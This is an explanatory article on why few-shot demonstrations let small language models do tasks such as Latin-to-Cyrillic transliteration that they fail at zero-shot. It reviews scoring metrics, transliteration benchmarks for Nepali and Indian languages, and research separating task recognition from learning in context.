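# Why few-shot examples enable behaviours that small language models lack zero-shot

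## What changes when a prompt contains examples

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, the text that a language model receives, before the case the user wants solved. Each worked input-output pair is called a demonstration, and the unsolved case is called the query. A k-shot prompt contains k demonstrations, so a zero-shot prompt contains none and only names or describes the task. Some small language models (up to about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) fail at a task zero-shot but manage it when the prompt includes a few demonstrations. One such task is transliteration, which means writing a word in another script while keeping its sound or spelling, regardless of its meaning. For example, the romanised Russian word *zima* ("winter") becomes зима.

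The model's parameters, also called weights, are the same whether or not the prompt contains demonstrations. Any improvement from the demonstrations must therefore come from computation over the prompt, and it disappears when they are removed. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning, though the model may not be learning in the ordinary sense. It may already have had the ability and needed the demonstrations only to bring it out.

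Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made few-shot prompting prominent in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, though they credit earlier work on GPT-2 with the basic approach. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as fitted into the prompt (typically 10 to 100). Five of their tests were letter puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after the experimenters had inserted a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. It solved 8.26% of cases with no demonstrations, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. In another, it had to recover words spelled backwards, and it solved fewer than 0.5% of cases in all three conditions.

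GPT-3 is not a small model, but Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with size. Demonstrations thus seemed to help larger models more, so a small model that goes from failure to success on transliteration needs a separate explanation. Brown and colleagues left the mechanism open. Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models), later included the same question in his list of open problems in the field. He suggested starting with one concrete few-shot task that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) or GPT-NeoX (20 billion) can already do.

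### Two demonstrations and two queries

Suppose a prompt contains two demonstrations, mir → мир and dom → дом, followed by a query. If the query is rim, the right answer is рим, and the demonstrations show every letter pair the model needs: r/р and i/и occur in the first, and m/м occurs in both. If the query is zima, the right answer is зима, but the demonstrations never show з or а. The model cannot infer з from them, so it has to get that letter from its weights.

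A model that answers zima correctly must therefore have known part of the letter mapping beforehand, but a correct answer to rim doesn't show whether the model assembled рим from the prompt or already knew all three letters.

These words were chosen to be easy. Russian has many competing romanisation standards, so х can appear as *kh*, *h*, *x* or *ch*, and Russian passports have used a standard since 2013 in which both и and й become *i*. Converting a word back into Cyrillic can therefore require knowing the word itself, or at least the convention used, and an example in the prompt can show which convention that is.

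Language models receive text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Brown and colleagues report an average of about 0.7 words per token for GPT-3. Tokenisers differ in how they split text. One might keep *mir* whole and split мир into three, and real tokenisers may well split the four example words differently from one another. If both sides of mir → мир are single tokens, the model receives two vocabulary entries with no letters visible in either, and it can use the letter pairs only if it has learned in training how those tokens are spelled. The demonstrations show every letter pair on the page, but whether a given model can use them depends on its tokeniser and on what it has learned about the spelling of its tokens.

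### From the prompt to the next token

These models are transformers that predict text one token at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. If рим takes three tokens, the model first produces р, then predicts и from the text that now includes р.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the inside of such a model in a way that suits the puzzle about demonstrations. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position in the text. The model then applies a stack of layers, each made of an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). Each part reads the residual stream and adds its own output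 to it, so the stream is a running sum:

final vector = embedding + sum of all attention outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

At the last position, the final step, called the unembedding, turns this vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. (This leaves out some rescaling along the way.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For the model to produce рим, the first token of рим must have a higher logit than every other token, including the first token of *rim*.

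An MLP works on one position at a time. Moving information between positions is the job of the attention heads, several of which run side by side in each attention part. A head at position *i* gives a weight *A*(*i*, *j*) to each position *j* up to and including its own, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds to the stream at *i* the vector

*W*_O · Σ_j *A*(*i*, *j*) · *W*_V · *x*_j

where *x*_j is the residual stream at position *j*, and *W*_V and *W*_O are matrices fixed in training. The weights *A* settle where the head looks. The two matrices settle what it takes from there and in what form it writes it down. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate matters, and a head can look at мир in the first demonstration without carrying over anything as specific as the letter м.

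A transformer with no layers is a useful limiting case. It embeds a token and unembeds it again, so its prediction depends only on the current token, and the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another. If the prompt ends in an arrow, this model predicts the same thing next whether or not the demonstrations mir → мир and dom → дом appear earlier in the text.

The architecture of a full transformer likewise means that anything specific the demonstrations contribute to the first token of the answer must reach the final arrow through attention heads, in one or more steps. Longer prompts also shift the query to a later position, but that shift carries no information about Cyrillic. What the attention heads carry could be individual letters, a compact representation of the task, or little more than a bias towards Cyrillic output. Distinguishing these possibilities requires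 interventions, in which researchers replace or remove internal activations and measure how the answer changes.

Zero-shot performance also depends on whether the model has been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. A base model has learned only to continue text. The prompt "Write rim in Cyrillic" works as a request for an instruction-tuned model, but for a base model it is the opening of a document, which could reasonably continue with a list of further exercises. Demonstrations turn the task into a pattern to continue, which is what a base model was trained to do.

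Even an instruction-tuned model may fail zero-shot only because of how the prompt is worded. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tested four such models on nine classification datasets. Averaged over the datasets, an instruction that spelled out the permitted answers did about as well as five demonstrations. Comparing demonstrations with a vague instruction can therefore make them look more effective than they are.

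### Scoring an answer

Work on transliteration mostly uses two measures, and Azam, Sadique and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Specialization*, give the standard formulas for both. Exact-match accuracy, which they call top-1 accuracy, is the percentage of outputs identical to the reference answer. Character error rate (CER) gives credit for near misses:

CER = edit distance between output and reference ÷ number of characters in the reference

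The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A lower distance is better. Some possible outputs for the query rim, with рим as the reference, score as follows.

| Output | What happened | Exact match | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| рим | Correct | Yes | 0 |
| рым | One wrong vowel | No | 1/3 |
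| мир | The first demonstration's answer, copied | No | 2/3 |
| rim | Latin letters left as they were | No | 3/3 = 1 |
| обод | The English word "rim", translated into Russian | No | 4/3 |

CER can exceed 1, as the last row shows, because the output can be longer than the reference. Both measures also compare characters literally. *Rim*, Russian for Rome, is normally capitalized, but a case-sensitive scorer would give Рим the same CER of 1/3 as рым. Latin *a* and Cyrillic а look alike but are different characters, so зима with a Latin last letter fails exact match.

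A model can have a better character error rate (CER) than another but lower word accuracy. In tests by Azam and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 62.54% accuracy on Bengali words with a CER of 0.129, while Gemma-3-27B-it, a 27-billion-parameter model, reached only 48.51% on Kannada words with a slightly better CER of 0.120. Neither model is small, and the prompt template printed in the paper contains two example words. Because the languages differ, these results don't rank the models, but they do show that a model can have a low CER and still get many words slightly wrong.

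Input length also affects scores. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) reports a higher character error rate (CER) on inputs of under five words for all three of its purpose-built transliteration models, and attributes this to the ambiguity of short inputs. Scores on single words also vary more because one wrong character in a three-letter word like рим gives a CER of one third.

A bigger problem for zero-shot comparisons is that models may answer in full sentences. A model that replies with a sentence containing рим has transliterated correctly, but it fails exact match and gets a very high CER. Demonstrations fix this by showing answers that contain only the word. Unless the scorer extracts the word first, part of the measured gain comes from shorter answers rather than better transliteration.

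### Three things a correct answer needs

To transliterate "rim" into "рим", the model needs to identify which task the prompt means, map each letter correctly (r to р and so on), and write in Cyrillic.

*Rim* is also an English word, so a model that mistakes the task for translation can produce обод with no error in letters or script. A model that writes рым has identified the task and the script but made an error in the mapping. The output *rim* is harder to interpret, because the model may not have recognised the task, or it may have recognised it and still given the Latin token the highest logit. That second possibility is why script is counted separately, although anyone told to write a word in Cyrillic would consider the script part of the task. Information about the task can be present in the residual stream without determining which token gets the highest logit.

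Long and colleagues made a comparable split for classification. They sorted each model's answers by whether they named a permitted label and whether they did so in a form the scorer could recognise, then compared answers to the same questions with and without five demonstrations. To calculate the part of the gain due to the label space, for example, they counted the correct answers gained when outputs moved into the permitted set, subtracted those lost when outputs moved out of it, and divided by the number of questions. They attributed the remaining gain to discrimination, which is choosing better among answers that were valid both with and without demonstrations.

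With randomly chosen demonstrations, label space and format accounted for much of the improvement, and their effect was positive for every model and task. Discrimination was inconsistent, getting worse for at least one model on every dataset, but it improved markedly when the researchers chose demonstrations similar to the query.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) also isolates the effect of the label space. It compared demonstrations labelled at random from the true set of labels with demonstrations labelled with random English words. Neither version shows the correct mapping from inputs to labels. Yet in models that predict the label from the input, performance was 5 to 16 percentage points lower with the English words, so seeing the possible answers helped. In models that score the input given the label, the difference was 0 to 2 points.

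The obvious parallel in transliteration is the script, since мир and дом show at least that answers consist of Cyrillic letters. But demonstrations can display all of the few labels a classifier picks from, whereas a transliterator has to build a string that usually appears nowhere in the prompt. The mapping therefore probably matters more here than discrimination did in those experiments. Of the four models that Long and colleagues tested, only Mistral 7B counts as small.

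For the query rim, the two demonstrations could in principle supply all three requirements: the task, the script and the letters. For zima, they could supply the first two but only half of the letters, so a model that still writes зима must get з and а from its weights.

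## How transliteration fails without examples, and in which models

A model that gets *zima* wrong without examples may have performed the wrong task, chosen the wrong letters or used the wrong script. Its output can help identify which error it made.

| Type of failure | Possible output for *zima* | Requirement it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | An English sentence about the word | Task |
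| Translating | winter | Task |
| Copying the input | zima | Task or script |
| Using the wrong script | ζίμα, or zима with a Latin z | Script |
| Stopping early or looping | Nothing, or endless blank lines | Usually the task |
| Right script, wrong letters | жима | Letter mapping |

The output is often weak evidence of why the model failed. A model that writes зіма may have picked the wrong letter for *i*, or it may have treated the word as Belarusian, where зіма is the correct spelling. A blank answer is even weaker evidence, because the model might also have got the letters wrong if it had written any.

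Demonstrations should help with some types of failure more than others. If a model's zero-shot answers are mostly English sentences, two demonstrations could improve them a lot by making the task and the script fairly clear. Demonstrations would help less if the model already answers in Cyrillic but uses the wrong letters.

### Two tests in Romanized Nepali

Nepali's standard script is Devanagari, but many people type the language in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling. Two studies from 2026 gave small models instructions and compared their answers with references in this romanised form. The models had to compose an answer in Nepali rather than convert a given word, which isn't quite transliteration, so the results are better evidence about how models handle the task and output form than about how they map letters.

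Rimal and Rimal (2026), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen3-8B, open models from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. They ran each model on 1,000 test examples with no demonstrations, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 9,000 examples and tested it again. One of their measures was chrF++, which builds on the overlap in short character sequences between an output and its reference:

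chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R ÷ (β² · P + R)

P is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output, and setting β to 2 gives R more weight than P. The "++" version also counts short word sequences. Scores run from 0 to 100.

Rimal and Rimal also printed each model's answers to ten questions, which give a better idea of what went wrong than the scores do.

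| Model | Zero-shot answers to the ten questions | chrF++, zero-shot | chrF++, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 empty, 2 copies of the prompt, 2 others | 8.15 | 26.97 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5 with only blank lines, 5 others, mostly off-task English | 4.95 | 23.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 in English, 1 in Devanagari, 1 garbled | 13.10 | 27.47 |

Llama copied the question and the material twice, once when asked to correct a sentence and once when asked to pick the item in a list that wasn't a fruit. When asked for a story about a clever jackal, it wrote five words ending in *ekta jinish*, Bengali for "a thing". Mistral described the jackal as a dish made with rice flour and yogurt.

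Qwen3-8B often understood the question. It explained cache memory, operating systems and the internet, but in English. Rimal and Rimal call this a bias towards the scripts that dominated its training. But none of the ten questions asks for Latin letters, and Qwen used Devanagari, the standard script for Nepali, for the only one that explicitly asks for an answer in Nepali. Its choice of script was wrong only by a standard that the prompt didn't state and an example would have shown.

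Rimal and Rimal attribute Llama's empty replies to the tokeniser, which they think cuts romanised Nepali into too many rare fragments, but they didn't count the fragments. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues a document, and a document can end after a question. This may also explain why Qwen3-8B behaved differently. The study describes all three models as base models, but one of Qwen's replies opens with "Sure! Here's how you can complete this sentence", which sounds like the output of an instruction-tuned model.

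*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how much each tokeniser fragmented words. Gemma's tokeniser split the words least, at 2.72 tokens per word, yet Gemma scored worst on every measure after fine-tuning. This result doesn't establish why Llama-3.1-8B produced no output, but it is evidence against using fragmentation to predict which model will perform well.

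Without demonstrations, 54% to 92% of the outputs in this second study were English-like, and chrF++ was 10 to 14. Fine-tuning on 9,000 examples raised chrF++ to between 29.0 and 30.6. Half of the instructions were in English, so English was a reasonable guess at the intended output language. The zero-shot results also depended on the prompt's wording. Pant and colleagues tried two prompts, and a different model appeared to gain most from fine-tuning with each.

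They also measured how well the models could predict the reference answers, in bits per byte (BPB):

BPB = −log₂ *p*(reference) ÷ length of the reference in bytes

Fine-tuning lowered bits per byte (BPB) from 2.23–2.41 to 0.78–0.84. A Latin letter takes one byte, so the models typically gave the correct next letter a probability of about 20% before fine-tuning and about 57% after it. A random guess among 26 letters and a space would give less than 4%. The models could therefore partly predict romanised Nepali before fine-tuning, when they mostly wrote English. Some of that ability comes from letter patterns common to many languages. But the models also see the correct preceding text when BPB is measured, and a few words of it show them which language and spelling to continue with, much as a demonstration would.

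Part of the zero-shot failure came from spelling conventions. Pant and colleagues produced their reference transliterations with an automatic converter that writes *nepala* where people usually write *Nepal*. In a sample of 1,233 sentences, 29.4% of the words had more than one syllable-like unit and ended in a vowel like the final *a* in *nepala*, which everyday spelling often drops. A model that wrote ordinary romanised Nepali would lose points on many of these words.

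Neither study tried putting demonstrations in the prompt. Fine-tuning eliminated the empty answers and the answers in English, but 9,000 training examples can teach vocabulary and spelling as well as the form of the answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement two or three demonstrations could have achieved.

### Scores on Indian-language words

Azam and colleagues tested transliteration from Latin letters into the native scripts of ten Indian languages. They compared general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B-it, with IndicXlit, a model built for the task that works character by character. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, with the character error rate (CER) in brackets. Each figure is an average over up to four word lists: general vocabulary, frequent words, foreign names and Indian names.

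| Language | GPT-4o | Gemma-3-27B-it | IndicXlit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 52.31 (0.156) | 38.15 (0.214) | 46.28 (0.173) |
| Gujarati | 51.46 (0.130) | 39.65 (0.164) | 52.40 (0.132) |
| Hindi | 62.58 (0.097) | 51.20 (0.134) | 57.98 (0.116) |
| Kannada | 58.51 (0.099) | 40.50 (0.147) | 62.92 (0.093) |
| Malayalam | 43.51 (0.178) | 31.62 (0.219) | 48.38 (0.167) |
| Marathi | 59.24 (0.112) | 45.48 (0.159) | 58.16 (0.119) |
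| Panjabi | 39.37 (0.188) | 31.86 (0.221) | 38.91 (0.195) |
| Tamil | 59.55 (0.103) | 44.65 (0.143) | 55.09 (0.119) |
| Telugu | 62.34 (0.090) | 51.00 (0.124) | 64.11 (0.096) |
| Urdu | 53.63 (0.134) | 43.04 (0.178) | 46.05 (0.166) |

The prompt behind these scores includes an example with two solved words, *namaste* and *aadar* in the Hindi version, so the scores are not zero-shot. It also names the task and the script and asks for a bare list of answers. These instructions and the example address most of the reasons the Nepali answers failed, but Gemma still got more than half of the words right in only two languages.

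The error rates suggest that most of the remaining mistakes were wrong letters in the right script. An output that shares no character with the reference has a CER of at least 1. Gemma's average CER on Kannada was 0.147, so at most 14.7% of its outputs were entirely in the wrong script. Since 59.5% of its outputs were wrong, most of the wrong ones contained at least some of the right Kannada characters.

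Gemma came within 5 percentage points of GPT-4o on foreign names in every language, but trailed it by between 10 and 38 points on frequent native words, with the largest difference in Kannada (26.05% against 64.20%). Both lists used the same prompt, so failure to recognise the task can't explain the contrast. A plausible reason is that everyday words have fixed spellings that a model must have learned, and GPT-4o has learned more of them. The same Latin spelling can also stand for several words. The converter that Pant and colleagues used turns both Nepali पनि ("also") and पानी ("water") into *pani*, and two demonstrations of other words wouldn't tell a model which one to write.

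Azam and colleagues sorted errors by hand for some of the stronger models, using about 1,000 words. Most errors were misspellings, some of which changed the pronunciation. The models rarely translated words instead of transliterating them, though GPT-4o did turn *asieen* into the Marathi word for "Asian". GPT-4o also occasionally changed script in the middle of a word, writing *Fayetteville* with a Gujarati first letter and the rest in Latin.

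Measuring what demonstrations contribute would require testing the same small model on the same words with zero, one, two, four and more demonstrations, keeping the instruction fixed. Neither the Nepali studies nor the Indian-language benchmark did this, so they leave the size of the few-shot gap in models of up to 8 billion parameters poorly measured. Sorting the errors by type at each step would also help show whether the model learned the letter mapping from the demonstrations. If the first demonstration removed the English sentences and later ones changed little, the model could probably already map the letters. It would suggest that the model was learning the mapping from the demonstrations if its letter accuracy improved slowly as more letters appeared in the prompt.

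### Size and instruction tuning

In the GPT-3 family, larger models gained more from few-shot examples, but those were base models from 2020, tested mostly on tasks other than transliteration. A small model today may still gain a lot from examples, because zero-shot performance depends on a model's training as well as its size.

Newer studies of model size have mixed results and seldom measure the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*, gave several models text in non-Latin scripts, always with three or seven demonstrations. In the BLOOM family, scores for finding names in a sentence rose from 52.9 at 560 million parameters to 65.6 at 7 billion. Topic classification scores rose from 41.5 to 53.5 on one dataset, but only from 46.1 to 48.1 on another. Larger models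 usually did better with demonstrations, but the study had no zero-shot condition, so they may have been better at the tasks anyway.

Fine-tuning can reduce the advantage of larger models. Pant and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.1-8B, whose tokeniser splits their references identically. After both models were fine-tuned on the same examples, the larger one scored only 0.68 points higher on chrF++.

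Instruction tuning could narrow the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance by raising the zero-shot score. A tuned model should already treat "Write zima in Cyrillic" as a request, while a base model may need demonstrations to do so.

Unless the tuning data include transliteration, instruction tuning teaches the model little new about which Cyrillic letter to write. It can even widen the measured gap by encouraging full-sentence answers. A fair test would compare the base and tuned versions of one model, using the same words and a scorer that extracts the answer.

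A strong model with precise instructions can still fail on an unfamiliar script. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, asked models to translate between invented languages. The prompt contained the complete rules but no solved sentences. Each rule gives matching forms in both languages, as in this example with English and Japanese:

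VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

This rule puts the verb (VB) before its object (NP) in English and after it in Japanese. Other rules pair individual words, such as "open" with *akemasu*. In the experiment, the words were invented too, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data, but the prompt showed each one in full in the target script. The model had to find the right words, put them in order and reproduce them, without working out any spelling.

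Petty and colleagues report that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, did best when the target language used Latin letters, moderately worse with Cyrillic and worse again with Hebrew. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, it got no sentence exactly right at any length or grammar size. This result may overstate the problem, because the same marks can be stored in different orders, and an exact-match scorer would treat these as different unless it standardised them first. The ordering of marks doesn't affect the decline from Latin to Cyrillic to plain Hebrew.

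The errors resemble those in transliteration. In one Cyrillic sentence, a Latin source word remained untranslated. In another, a Devanagari letter appeared inside a Cyrillic word. Petty and colleagues suggest that models favour token sequences like those in their training data, even when the prompt contains the correct answer. Their results show that a model can fail to output the correct spelling given in the prompt, a problem that also arises when a demonstration contains the letter a query needs. The study used no demonstrations, so it didn't test whether solved examples would have helped.

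### When examples do not help

The clearest case of small models gaining little from demonstrations comes from tasks that don't involve transliteration. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained models of 467 million, 709 million and 1.03 billion parameters from scratch on eight languages, then tested them with zero, one, two and four demonstrations. In one test, the models chose the right ending to a short story. In the other, they chose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Both tests offer two options per question, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

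For English stories, the accuracy of the models trained on ordinary text was as follows.

| Parameters | No demonstrations | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 467 million | 53.2% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| 709 million | 59.4% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| 1.03 billion | 60.0% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 61.2% |

Larger models were more accurate, but demonstrations raised accuracy by at most 2 points. In Hindi, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 52.8% without demonstrations to 47.0% with four. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes were small across all languages and model sizes, and that accuracy often rose and fell as they added demonstrations.

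The way they scored the answers may explain part of this. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the two options and counted the more probable one as its answer, rather than letting it write freely. The model therefore can't answer in the wrong language, use the wrong script or add a polite introduction, so demonstrations have none of those errors to correct. The remaining difficulty is understanding the story, and seeing a few other stories with their endings helps little with that. The result is a reason not to expect demonstrations to improve every task, but it doesn't rule out a large gain in transliteration.

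In a more relevant comparison from the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave models trained on ordinary text both the stories and the demonstrations in Latin letters. Without demonstrations, the largest model scored 58.4% on Russian stories in Cyrillic and 44.8% on romanised ones. Four demonstrations raised the romanised score only to 47.8%, still below chance. The model had learned Russian in Cyrillic, and the demonstrations did not enable it to apply that knowledge to the new spelling.

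Ma and colleagues found something similar in larger models. With seven demonstrations, BLOOM-7B scored 53.5 on one topic-classification test in the original script, but 24.3 when both the demonstrations and the query were in Latin letters. The task and possible topics were the same. The demonstrations could show what kind of answer to give, but they couldn't make the romanised sentences as easy for the model to understand as the originals. In name finding, however, the romanised version scored slightly higher (66.7 against 65.6), perhaps because many names look alike across languages in Latin letters.

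Demonstrations also let the model make a new error, repeating an answer from the prompt such as мир. The output will be well-formed Cyrillic of about the right length. CER alone may not reveal the copying, because the copied word can share letters with the correct one by chance. A scorer can catch it by checking whether each wrong output is identical to an answer in the prompt. Without that check, a model that only repeats Cyrillic words from the prompt looks much like one that understands the task but gets some letters wrong.

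## Recognising a known task or learning a new mapping

The demonstrations mir → мир and dom → дом could help a small model transliterate *rim* in two ways. If the model can already transliterate, it may need the demonstrations only to identify the task, which researchers call task recognition. Alternatively, it may work out the letter pairs from the demonstrations and apply them to the new word, which is called task learning. Recognition alone uses only what the model's weights already hold, so a letter pair absent from the training data could come only from task learning.

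### Demonstrations as pointers to a known task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that GPT-3 often learned nothing from its few-shot prompts. They said demonstrations mainly serve as "task location", directing the model to a task it has already learned. Their example was translation. Ten pairs of French and English sentences can't contain the vocabulary and grammar of both languages, so a model that translates a new sentence well must already have that knowledge in its weights.

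If demonstrations only help a model recognise a task it already knows, a well-written zero-shot prompt should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on translation with two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie, which they assumed had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored the translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences an output shares with a reference translation.

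| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the original GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Format from the original GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

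Changing the wording alone raised Curie's zero-shot score from 18.7 to 33.3, which was higher than its score with ten demonstrations in the original format. Adding one demonstration to the two-label prompt lowered both models' scores, apparently because they treated the example as the start of a continuous story.

The experiment covers one language pair and doesn't show that demonstrations are useless. Brown and colleagues reported 36.4 and 38.3 for the corresponding models with 64 demonstrations, higher than any zero-shot prompt in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun that condition. The argument from translation also applies only partly to transliteration, because a few words can cover much of the 33-letter Russian alphabet, while a few sentences can't convey the vocabulary of French. Learning transliteration from the prompt is therefore at least feasible.

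### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) described task recognition mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. They start from the fact that the sentences in a document are related. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document it is reading. The same kind of inference would let it complete "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

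Bayes' rule describes how such an inference should go:

P(task | demonstrations) ∝ P(task) × P(demonstrations | task)

P(task) is the prior, the probability of the task before any demonstrations. P(demonstrations | task) is the likelihood, the probability of these demonstrations if that were the task. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tasks add up to 1, gives the posterior on the left.

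Suppose, for illustration, that a model initially gives transliteration a probability of 5%, and that each demonstration is 100 times more likely under transliteration than under the alternatives. The odds start at 5 to 95. One demonstration multiplies them by 100, giving 500 to 95, or a probability of 84%. A second raises them to 50,000 to 95, or 99.8%.

To predict an answer, the model averages over the tasks it considers possible:

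P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, query) × P(task | demonstrations)

The sum runs over tasks and leaves out what the query itself reveals about the task. If the model gets *zima* right 60% of the time when it transliterates and never otherwise, its accuracy rises from 3% with no demonstrations to 50% with one and 60% with two, and a third adds almost nothing. If the model is only recognising tasks it already knows, then, its accuracy should rise steeply and level off at a height that depends on what it knew beforehand.

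The factor of 100 also depends on the word. *Park* → парк is both a correct transliteration and a correct translation from English, so it would barely help distinguish the two tasks. *Dom* → дом is much better evidence for transliteration because *dom* isn't an everyday English word for a house.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on transformers trained from scratch on about 10 million tokens of artificial text. They generated each document from one of five "concepts", or sets of rules about which tokens tend to follow which. The models then received prompts with up to 64 examples, and their accuracy rose with the number of examples and the length of each. When all the training documents came from a single concept, additional examples didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the prompts followed five concepts that were absent from training. Bayes' rule predicts this, since a task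 with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the demonstrations are. But the model in that last test had only 29 million parameters and was trained on only five concepts, so its failure is weak evidence about what an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from a prompt.

The calculation with 5% and 100 also leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, but Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. It ignores how odd a prompt looks as a document, too. Real text rarely jumps from мир to *dom*, and this mismatch can mislead the model. Their proof therefore requires the evidence in each example to outweigh the mismatch:

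Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the correct task and θ is any other task. KL_j measures how much predictions of the *j*-th token of an example differ between the two tasks, and the ε terms bound the error from the abrupt start of each example and from the separators between examples. Longer examples add more terms to the left side, but a word like мир adds only a few. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, so it doesn't cover a prompt with two.

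There is also evidence that language models don't update as Bayes' rule requires. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that they violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that a forecaster shouldn't expect its forecast to drift in a known direction as more examples of the same kind arrive. The formula is therefore best taken as a description of how recognition could behave, not as the computation inside the model.

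### Wrong labels in the demonstrations

If demonstrations only identify the task, wrong answers in them should do little harm, as long as those answers still look right for the task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations and six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with average drops of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

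A random label is right half the time when there are only two options, so the researchers also tried labels that were always wrong. With these labels, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification, but in multiple choice it kept 97% of what it had gained from correct demonstrations. On both kinds of task it still did better than with no demonstrations.

The small average drop partly reflects a low starting point. When GPT-J predicted labels directly, it did little better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could not lower its scores much. On one financial news dataset, where it started further above chance, they lowered its score by nearly 14 points. The study also did not test text generation, because it is hard to write an output that is wrong for its input yet typical of the task. This is easy for transliteration, where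 one can swap the answers between words.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition separately from learning. They defined recognition as depending on the inputs and the labels but not on how the two are paired, so they measured it with random labels. To measure learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, reassigned for each prompt. A model could then score well only by learning which number went with which kind of text.

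They tested 16 classification datasets on models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same at every size. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored around 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary numbers, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, and additional demonstrations hardly helped them. Two large models, GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and OPT at 66 billion, needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with arbitrary numbers as with the true labels. Pan and colleagues concluded that small models can recognise tasks but can't learn new ones from a prompt. (They list Babbage at 1.3 billion parameters and Curie at 6.7 billion, well below the sizes that Reynolds and McDonell had inferred.)

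When the labels in the demonstrations are flipped, recognising the known task and learning the new mapping lead to opposite answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) labelled every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative one "positive", but scored answers against the true labels. A model that followed the demonstrations should therefore score below 50%. With 16 demonstrations per label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance.

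Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31% accuracy, but its tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. However, the same study found some task learning even in small models, which beat guessing on four of the seven datasets when "foo" and "bar" replaced the labels.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) repeated the flipped-label test on LLaMA and Falcon models, with 100 runs per condition. Flipping the labels usually lowered performance significantly when the models had beaten guessing with the true labels. This shows that models don't completely ignore how the examples pair inputs with labels. Small models may still fail to reverse their answers, because accuracy can drop without falling below 50%.

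All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the claim that small models can't learn a mapping needs checking on newer ones.

### Ciphers that a model can and cannot solve

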